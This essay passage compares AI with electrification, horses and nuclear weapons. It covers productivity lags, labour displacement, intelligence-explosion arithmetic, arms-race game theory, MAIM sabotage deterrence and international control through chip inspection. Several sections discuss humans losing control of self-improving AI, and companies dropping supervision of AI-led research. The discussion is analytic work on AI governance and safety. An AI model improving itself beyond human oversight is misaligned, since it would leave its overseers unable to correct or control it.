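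Engineers had good reason to hesitate over unit drive. It gave each machine its own motor, which had to be large enough for that machine's heaviest load. Machines that shared a motor rarely all needed full power at once, so unit drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity. It also saved little money on energy. Devine puts energy at between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% cut in energy use would have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

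The main gain came from removing the shafts. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes through space that belts had filled. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey because the roof no longer held up tons of rotating machinery. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

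### Forty years of waiting

At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. The table shows their later shares alongside the growth in output per hour of work, calculated from the index Devine gives.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
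| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Homes were also slow to adopt electric light. By David's figures, only 3% of American homes had it in 1899, twenty years after Edison's lamp, and even in towns the share was 8%.

By 1919, electric motors had taken over half the work in factories, but productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. It surged over the next ten years. The surge reached almost every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause, and David found that it was strongest where factories had moved to unit drive.

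Rising wages also contributed. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War and that laws in the 1920s kept it low. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to get more out of each worker just as they were building factories that made it possible. The 72% therefore overstates what electricity would have done alone.

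David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. An owner with sound shafts and a sound building would lose money by scrapping them, so the new layout mostly came with new plants. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Power from central stations also remained expensive until about 1914, and factory architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new approach and work out its details for each industry.

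Some of these causes also apply to AI. A hospital or an insurance company has procedures, job descriptions and record systems that suit human workers, and these still work, as the shafts did. Few managers know what the office equivalent of a single-storey factory would look like. But AI doesn't have to wait for cheap supply or new wires, since anyone with a phone can already use it. The dynamo's history is therefore a reason to expect some delay in AI's effects, but a poor basis for expecting the delay to last forty years.

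### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across the economy and that prompts further inventions. David and Wright quote a stricter definition, which requires that the technology have plenty of room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many different products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Two technologies are complementary when each makes the other more valuable, as the electric motor and the assembly line did.

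AI is probably a general-purpose technology, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) classes it as one, along with steam and electricity. But this classification is not enough to predict how soon AI's effects will arrive. Lists of general-purpose technologies run from the waterwheel to the laser, and David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many revolutions.

All these technologies require users to put effort into reorganising before they see much benefit. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this effort distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year, and it moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work for two years.

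| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

Plotted over time, the last column dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. The dip overstates the firm's loss, because statisticians count the goods it makes but not the valuable new way of working that the ten workers were developing. The later figure overstates the firm's performance because it also leaves out this investment. Some of the extra 15 units are a return on the 20 units the firm gave up earlier.

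The J-curve is easy to misuse because a useless technology would also produce the initial dip. A firm that has wasted money on software can claim that the gains are still to come. Telling the two cases apart takes other evidence, such as firms that have finished reorganising doing better than those that haven't started. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, warned that much of the effort in such a transition goes into dead ends and that nothing guarantees a good outcome.

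David's forecast for computers was fairly accurate. He judged that the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified around 1900, which meant the benefits were still some way off. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, says this made David look prescient. The boom faded in the mid-2000s, so it was much less impressive than the earlier one in the factories.

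David thought the personal computer's generality was part of the trouble. In the 1970s offices could buy dedicated word processors built for contracts and forms. Personal computers replaced these word processors because they were more flexible, but each office then had to work out how to use such a general machine. Staff spent time on formatting, backups and new versions of the software. Users of a chatbot that will attempt any request are in a similar position.

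### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view on this history and predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that will decide its own future.

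*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three things that headline writers conflate. Methods are general techniques such as LLMs, applications are the products that developers build with them, and adoption is what happens when people and firms change how they work. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example: the LLM is the method, a code editor with AI in it is the application, and early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps. Methods can improve sharply in a month, but applications and adoption each have their own limits on how fast they can advance.

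The danger of practising in the real world is one limit on how fast AI applications arrive. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned in a few hours to beat any human at chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because a crash can kill someone.

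Hidden faults can also delay a technology's effects. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do that once they suspect sepsis, so the tool had partly been predicting what they already knew.

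For adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and it raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second pair of numbers by the first shows what the estimate assumes:

$$\frac{0.125}{0.5}=\frac{0.875}{3.5}=0.25 .$$

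AI makes each hour of work in which people use it about 25% more productive. If people used the same tool for half their working hours and the gain held, their overall productivity would rise by 12.5%. A better benchmark score doesn't change the share of hours in which people use AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor want people to track how much AI is used as well as how capable it is.

The evidence on dangerous applications is less convincing than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety and note that regulators often enforce the limit. The slowness is therefore partly a choice by governments and firms, which could choose differently if a rival country or competitor seemed to be getting ahead.

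If harm arises mainly when people deploy AI, and deployment is gradual, society has time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators responded by introducing curbs such as pauses in trading. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover. They oppose drastic measures to stop a superintelligence from escaping control, because they think these would worsen ordinary problems such as inequality if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

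Many readers of *AI as Normal Technology* took "normal" to mean predictable or harmless. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, replied that AI's effects are hard to foresee, so institutions must be able to adapt, and that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. It conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence about how quickly firms reorganise.

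A stronger objection is that resilience relies on shocks being small enough to recover from, as the Flash Crash was when trading could resume afterward. Learning from accidents is a suitable policy for a technology if its worst accident is survivable, and we cannot tell from the history of electricity whether that is true of AI.

### What happened to the horses

Electric motors made factory workers more productive, and their wages rose. But in 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost theirs to the tractor.

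Steam power increased the demand for horses in the United States. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, report that the number of horses and mules in the country grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways brought far more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them the last few miles. The internal combustion engine then took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

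So horses prospered for as long as machines left them enough to do. The same condition decides which precedent suits people: whether enough tasks remain at which they keep an advantage. Imagine a job made up of equal tasks, with a machine that does a share $a$ of them at no cost and in no time. A worker who spends the whole day on the rest produces

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as much as before. At $a = 0.5$ the worker's output doubles, and at $a = 0.9$ it is ten times as high. At $a = 1$ the employer doesn't need the worker at all. Until the last tasks go, the numbers look like electricity.

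Even before that point, more output per worker does not guarantee more jobs. If each worker produces twice as much and customers buy only 50% more, the employer needs a quarter fewer people. Early productivity data alone therefore cannot show how employment will change.

Economists sometimes point out that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least far behind. But people will keep their place only if some work pays them enough to live on. Horses had a comparative advantage too. Suppose a tractor could plough for $1 an acre and a horse could plough two acres a day. A farmer would then pay at most $2 a day for the horse, and if its feed and care cost $3, it would no longer be worth keeping for farm work.

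Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still have work. Once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that remains expensive, including jobs not yet invented. They think a growing part of human work will consist of controlling AI. People have retrained many times, which horses could not do. Unlike horses, people also own the machines, buy the products and vote, so they would have ways to share the proceeds even if machines took over most work.

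But new jobs help displaced workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI can. A tractor could not take over whatever work a horse might have moved into next, but a sufficiently general AI system could learn the new jobs too. The history of electricity offers no precedent for this, because electric motors never competed for the jobs of the people who rearranged the factories.

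The two comparisons also suggest different speeds. The benefits of electric motors came slowly because factories had to change around them. If AI became a "drop-in remote worker", which Toner doubts will happen soon, an employer could give it an existing job without changing anything else, and most of David's reasons for delay would no longer apply.

### Adoption and output in 2026

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. Electric light had reached 3% of American homes after twenty years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because homes had to be wired for electric light, and a weekly ChatGPT user may have asked only one question.

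Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The share reporting AI use in a US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). That is about six percentage points a year, compared with two a year for electric motors between 1899 and 1909. But the electrical figures measure how much of the work motors did, while the AI figures count a firm that uses AI for an occasional letter the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

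The best test of the step from activity to output comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Taking the largest figure for activity, the number of releases per unit of coding fell by more than half:

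$$\frac{1.3}{2.8}\approx 0.46 .$$

If the dynamo analogy holds, programmers are like a factory that has attached an electric motor to its old drive shaft. They write code much faster, but the people who test it, approve it and decide what to build work as before and become the bottleneck. Another explanation is that much of the extra code was never worth releasing. The flat downloads also suggest that the public has only so much use for new apps, a limit that no reorganisation will remove.

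These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on speed. They are weak evidence against Leontief, because horses also stayed in demand while machines did only part of the work. His effect should appear in occupations where AI already does nearly everything the customer wants. Narayanan and Kapoor say copywriters and translators have suffered substantial job losses, but regard such occupations as few.

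### A dynamo that designs dynamos

The most important difference between electricity and AI may be that AI can help to improve itself. Electricity did this to a small extent. According to Devine, the first large factory to use group drive was probably General Electric's plant at Schenectady, where 43 electric motors helped to make electrical equipment. But people had to design all the equipment, including any improvements to it.

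AI systems now do some of that work. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

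Cunningham and colleagues replied to the objection in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. A simple sum shows what that means. Suppose each unit of improvement in AI leads to a further $r$ units that researchers would not otherwise have found. The total from one initial unit is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \qquad (0 \le r < 1).$$

With $r = 0.3$ the total is about 1.4, and with $r = 0.6$ it is 2.5. If $r$ is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last and the total grows without limit. "Not yet self-sustaining" means $r$ is below 1 for now. That still allows considerable acceleration, and $r$ may rise as AI takes over more of the research.

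Makrehchi would see a sign of a break with the past if AI systems materially improved their own training without human oversight, or if change overwhelmed labour markets, schools and the law within months, when past technologies gave them years to adapt. Anthropic's figures do not meet the first test, because its staff supervise the work. But a company could drop that supervision to move faster, so the test partly measures how careful companies are.

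Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that their argument holds however fast methods improve. This is persuasive for drug trials and hospitals, which would still be slow. It is weaker for software, where AI can help build the application as well as the method and can deliver it to users the same day. If AI were already removing the delays, the effect should have appeared first in software, but releases there have risen far less than coding activity.

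## Nuclear weapons: chain reactions, arms races and international control

People compare AI that helps to improve AI to a nuclear chain reaction because each round of improvement, like each round of fission, can be larger or smaller than the last. They also compare AI with nuclear technology for other reasons. Some see the rivalry between the United States and China as a second Cold War. Others want the kind of international control that governments tried to set up after Hiroshima. Such control could be a bad idea for AI even if AI research does behave like a chain reaction.

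### Turing's atomic pile

Lovelace had written that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. In 1950, Turing compared putting an idea into such a machine to striking a piano string with a hammer, because the string sounds for a while and then goes quiet. He also compared it to a neutron entering a small atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

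When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of them escape from the pile, and some enter other atoms without splitting them. Let $k$ be the average number of new splits that each split causes. A pile that begins with $N_0$ splits then has

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

in the $n$th generation. A larger pile has less surface for its volume, so fewer neutrons escape and $k$ is higher. Very small differences around 1 matter enormously, as the figures for a pile that starts with 1,000 splits show.

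| $k$ | Splits in generation 100 | Splits in generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | 21 million |

The speed of growth depends on the length of a generation as well as on $k$. At $k = 1.01$, the number of splits doubles about every 70 generations. In a bomb, a generation lasts roughly ten billionths of a second, so doubling takes less than a millionth of a second. If a generation of AI research took three months, the size of each round's improvement would take about 17 years to double at the same $k$.

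Reactors run at $k = 1$, and people can control them partly because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, emerge seconds or more after the split. As long as the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep going, its power changes slowly enough for operators to respond. AI research also has slow steps, such as long training runs and checks by people. A company that removed these steps to go faster would lose some of its time to react.

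### What would have to play the part of k

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

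Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees only the first improvement. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one, but the design after that may be harder to find. An explosion requires each improvement to enable another at least as large, and Good did not show that this would happen. He guessed it was fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost.

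Another difference is that Turing counted the ideas one mind produces in response to an idea, while Good needed to count improvements from one machine to the next. A machine might turn a hint about tides into a complete theory of tides without becoming any better at designing machines.

So $k$ corresponds to $r$ in the earlier sum about self-improving AI, where $r$ is the further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. Yudkowsky similarly treats Good's claim as a question about growth rates when a system reinvests its thinking in thinking better. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share in its AI research does not measure $r$, because it describes who does the work and not how much improvement the work yields.

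Neutrons are all alike, but discoveries are not, and researchers may find the easy ones first. Suppose $k$ starts at 1.5 and falls by a tenth in every round. The fourth round brings 2.7 times as much improvement as the original step, and after that the rounds shrink. The total comes to about 20 times the original step, which could still transform the world. (A bomb's chain reaction ends in a similar way, because the explosion drives the fuel apart and $k$ drops below 1.)

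Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that returns to extra computing power and data appear to diminish, which would lower $k$. But it adds that better algorithms might overcome this limit, with each system finding more efficient ways to train the next. The atomic pile shows only that a process can behave quite differently on either side of a threshold. Turing did not regard the comparison as a convincing argument and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

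### Szilard and secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb and tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several studies that draw lessons for AI from this period. Katja Grace concluded in 2015 that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous, though his campaign probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists think harder about how others might use their work.

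A popular story gives Leo Szilard much more credit. At his urging, Enrico Fermi did not publish his measurements of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists then tested impure graphite, wrongly decided it was unsuitable and chose heavy water, which crippled their programme. In 1989 the historian Mark Walker published a different account, based on German sources. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle had realised that impurities had spoiled the test, and he told the army's weapons office how to make graphite pure enough. The office preferred heavy water mainly on economic grounds. If Walker is right, the most famous example of successful scientific secrecy had little effect on Germany's choice.

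Leading AI laboratories have also begun to publish less, partly for fear of misuse. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz describes, points out that Soviet spies stole key ideas even from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He therefore rejects plans to delay AI safety research until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because a laboratory that relies on a secret lead may find its rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at nuclear control, add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

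Leaks may do more harm in AI than they did with nuclear weapons, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips and the skill to run it. Stolen bomb plans give a country a good start, but it still has to produce the plutonium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop the best-resourced state operations. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three.

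### Is the competition over AI an arms race?

Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed say that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because a warhead has one use, while advances in AI may also improve a country's hospitals. They see a possible arms race in military uses of AI, and many prefer "technology race" for the wider rivalry. Stafford and colleagues combined features of nuclear arms races with those of patent races, where being first brings a large reward. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. Barnhart instead compared AI competition to the Space Race, in which prestige was a major motive.

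Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the claim that a country has to race because its rival will. They treat the contest as a game between two countries and give each outcome an illustrative score, with higher numbers better.

| Outcome for one country | The usual case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | With cooperation or deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
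| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of scores, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But when both race, each scores 2, and each would have scored 3 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an arms race.

The score for a race between the two countries then falls because haste makes AI more dangerous. If AI advances twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Competition also gives companies a reason to move staff from safety to capabilities, and new laws take time to pass however fast the technology moves.

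Winning a race to build advanced AI may bring less benefit than winning the race for the atomic bomb, because a small lead may not be enough. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, and the difference between having one and having none was obvious. AI may improve more gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need AI at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15 to gain a decisive advantage, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or attacking the data centre. An intelligence explosion could produce the lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the system, in which case no country would have the advantage.

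In the last column the right choice depends on trust. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability $q$, it expects $5(1-q)$ from holding back and $3(1-q)+q$ from racing. Holding back is better when

$$5(1-q) > 3(1-q) + q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The two-thirds threshold depends on the invented scores, and someone who fears the rival's victory more than a loss of control could choose scores that restore the prisoner's dilemma. But the example shows how the choice of comparison might affect events. A government that hears "arms race" may raise its estimate of $q$ and start racing, which gives its rival a good reason to do the same. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little evidence of a real race to AGI between states. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released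 the weights of many leading models. They worried that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have destroyed it in return. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted this logic in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe the threat as preventive sabotage by rivals of any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The reasoning goes as follows:

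1. A state that is about to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, endangers its rivals either way. It may lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate them.
2. The rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project.
3. They have the means, from quietly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre.
4. Every state knows this, so none makes the attempt.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this situation may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage what the other is doing, and governments could deliberately strengthen both abilities.

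Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack and strike back, so a submarine that nobody can find helps to keep the peace. MAIM instead relies on AI projects that cannot survive an attack, and an undetectable data centre would undermine it. A state following MAIM also has to act before its rival succeeds, based on what its spies report, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see.

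AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. A made-up example shows why this is so serious. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence. A country's intelligence agencies would detect such a project 90% of the time, and in 5% of years without one they would raise a false alarm. When they do raise the alarm, the chance that the project exists is

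$$\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05}\approx 0.27 .$$

Nearly three out of four alarms would be false, and each might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

Another objection is that the threat is not believable. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had earlier criticised MAIM with two RAND colleagues, argues that neither country could carry out the basic threat without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between countries skilled at them. They also expect the largest AI projects to become harder to break into, perhaps because AI will find and fix the weaknesses. If only missiles were left, deterrence would be dangerously unstable.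 *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for governments to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, which requires guarding model weights. That security would probably make it harder for a rival to sabotage a project quietly.

MAIM also works only if leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that their rivals fear it. Otherwise, they will not expect an attack and so will not hold back. A nuclear bomb still requires uranium or plutonium, but better algorithms and hardware may eventually let developers pass today's AI frontier without giant data centres that rivals could attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow AI temporarily but not stop it. They are undecided about whether states should try it, because the delay would help safety research and an unrestrained race might carry just as much risk of nuclear war.

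The best point in MAIM's favour is that states may threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) start from the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn this willingness to act into deterrence. If they are right that states would act, the objections to MAIM are mostly reasons to improve communication and agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, and do not show that the danger would go away if governments ignored the idea.

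### The Baruch Plan

For a few years after 1944, influential people seriously discussed putting atomic energy under the control of an international body. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an American committee worked out the details in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations. An international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for fission and held a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity.

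The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is included in Hatz's review, explain that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system of control was working, while other countries gave up the chance to build their own. Zaidi and Dafoe identify more causes, including the growing hostility between the two countries, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington.

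The lesson for AI depends on which cause mattered most. If the Baruch Plan failed mainly because of secrecy and domestic politics, a better-prepared proposal might succeed while one country is still ahead. If it failed mainly because of the imbalance itself, an agreement may have to wait until the main powers are roughly level. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports the second explanation. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. But the Baruch Plan is a single case, so nobody can test whether it would have succeeded with one of these causes removed.

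### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors rely heavily on a simple balance:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{sent out} - \text{closing stock}.$$

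If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and sends out 90, it should have 530. If inspectors find only 522, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb.

Nuclear material accounting works because plutonium removed from a facility leaves a shortfall in the inventory. It would not detect the copying of a trained AI model, because the original weights stay where they were. Makrehchi, who compares the consequences of AI and nuclear technology but not their physics, makes the related point that models spread at little cost once their weights are public. He thinks traditional treaties may be too slow to keep up.

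The researchers in Hatz's review also object that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments do not agree about AI's risks as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Many of them therefore prefer to combine parts of several organisations, such as inspections from the IAEA and regular scientific assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

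### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Inspectors could count computer chips because a chip, like a kilogram of plutonium, can only be in one place at a time. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that this lets governments control AI through chips in a way they cannot through data or algorithms. Baker, whose study Hatz also reviewed, concludes that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than some verification problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

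Sastry and colleagues also point out where the likeness ends. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and controls on chips do little about a model that has already leaked. A further difficulty is that the dangerous quantity keeps changing. Physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, but better methods reduce the computing that a given level of AI requires. If they improved by 200% a year, the rate found when reviewers checked Cotra's forecast, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would in five years take

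$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^5}\approx 400$$

chips of the same kind. Inspectors could perhaps watch every site with 100,000 chips, but hardly every site with 400. Control of chips therefore looks more useful for the most advanced models, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect may go on needing large, visible data centres, than for keeping any particular ability out of reach for long.

Fairness is a problem here too. Under O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality, a complaint people also make about the nuclear treaties. An excluded country might see little difference between "Chips for Peace" and the Baruch Plan.

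Even willing governments would have to let inspectors in, and inspections can reveal secrets. Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that more complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An inspector who checks what a company is training in a data centre may likewise learn the company's training methods.

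### How useful is an imperfect comparison?

Hatz thinks critics who list such differences often miss the point. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to advise on AI, and found more in those works' reference lists. She selected 43 and sorted them into four areas.

| Area | Nuclear history used | A typical lesson for AI |
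|---|---|---|
| Early development | From the discovery of fission to the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, and a crisis can briefly make bold proposals acceptable |
| International security | Deterrence and the Cold War | Rivals need some shared idea of stability before they will hold back |
| Institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms treaties | Inspect hardware, because software is hard to check |
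| Safety rules within a country | Nuclear power stations | Developers should show that a system is safe before using it |

Her main finding is that these works often use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. The comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say precisely how AI differs. It also provides warnings, including evidence that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. Finally, it makes bold options easier to take seriously, because if statesmen once discussed handing the atomic bomb to an international body, people can discuss doing the same with the most powerful AI.

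Hatz's selection method somewhat favours this conclusion. Hatz left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Works by writers who think nuclear history has no lessons for AI are unlikely to have met both criteria. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weaker evidence that the lessons they draw are correct.

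Analysts also risk treating every similarity between AI and nuclear technology as a policy template and every difference as a warning, so that no difference counts against the comparison. This is harmless when someone works out what a difference implies, as with submarines and hidden data centres. It is less helpful when the difference is so large that another analogy would have been a better starting point. Bold policy options need the same care. Governments seriously considered the Baruch Plan, which is a reason to study an equivalent for AI, but its rejection is hardly a reason to expect agreement.

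The usual objections also weaken some uses of the nuclear analogy more than others, and none of them bears on whether $k$ is above or below 1. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, a total ban would sacrifice much more than a ban on bombs, but a rule about the few largest training runs would not affect most uses of AI. Difficulty of detection is a bigger problem for MAIM than for a treaty, because treaty members can agree to open their sites. Private development complicates both, though governments can license companies. Disagreement about the risks may be the hardest objection to overcome, since in 1945 nobody needed persuading that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

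The most optimistic works in the review are about nuclear power stations, not weapons. One of them, by Wasil and colleagues, recommends adopting the principle of "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation. AI developers would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below a limit set in advance. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, and they often do not know why a model behaves as it does.

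## Aircraft certification and drug approval as models for AI rules

Aircraft and drug companies, like the nuclear industry, have to show that their products are safe. People who want stricter rules for AI often ask for "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, or for something like an aviation regulator. They may want approval before use, a burden of proof on the maker, independent investigation of accidents, or confidential reporting of near misses. A government could adopt any one of these without the others.

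### How the two industries do it

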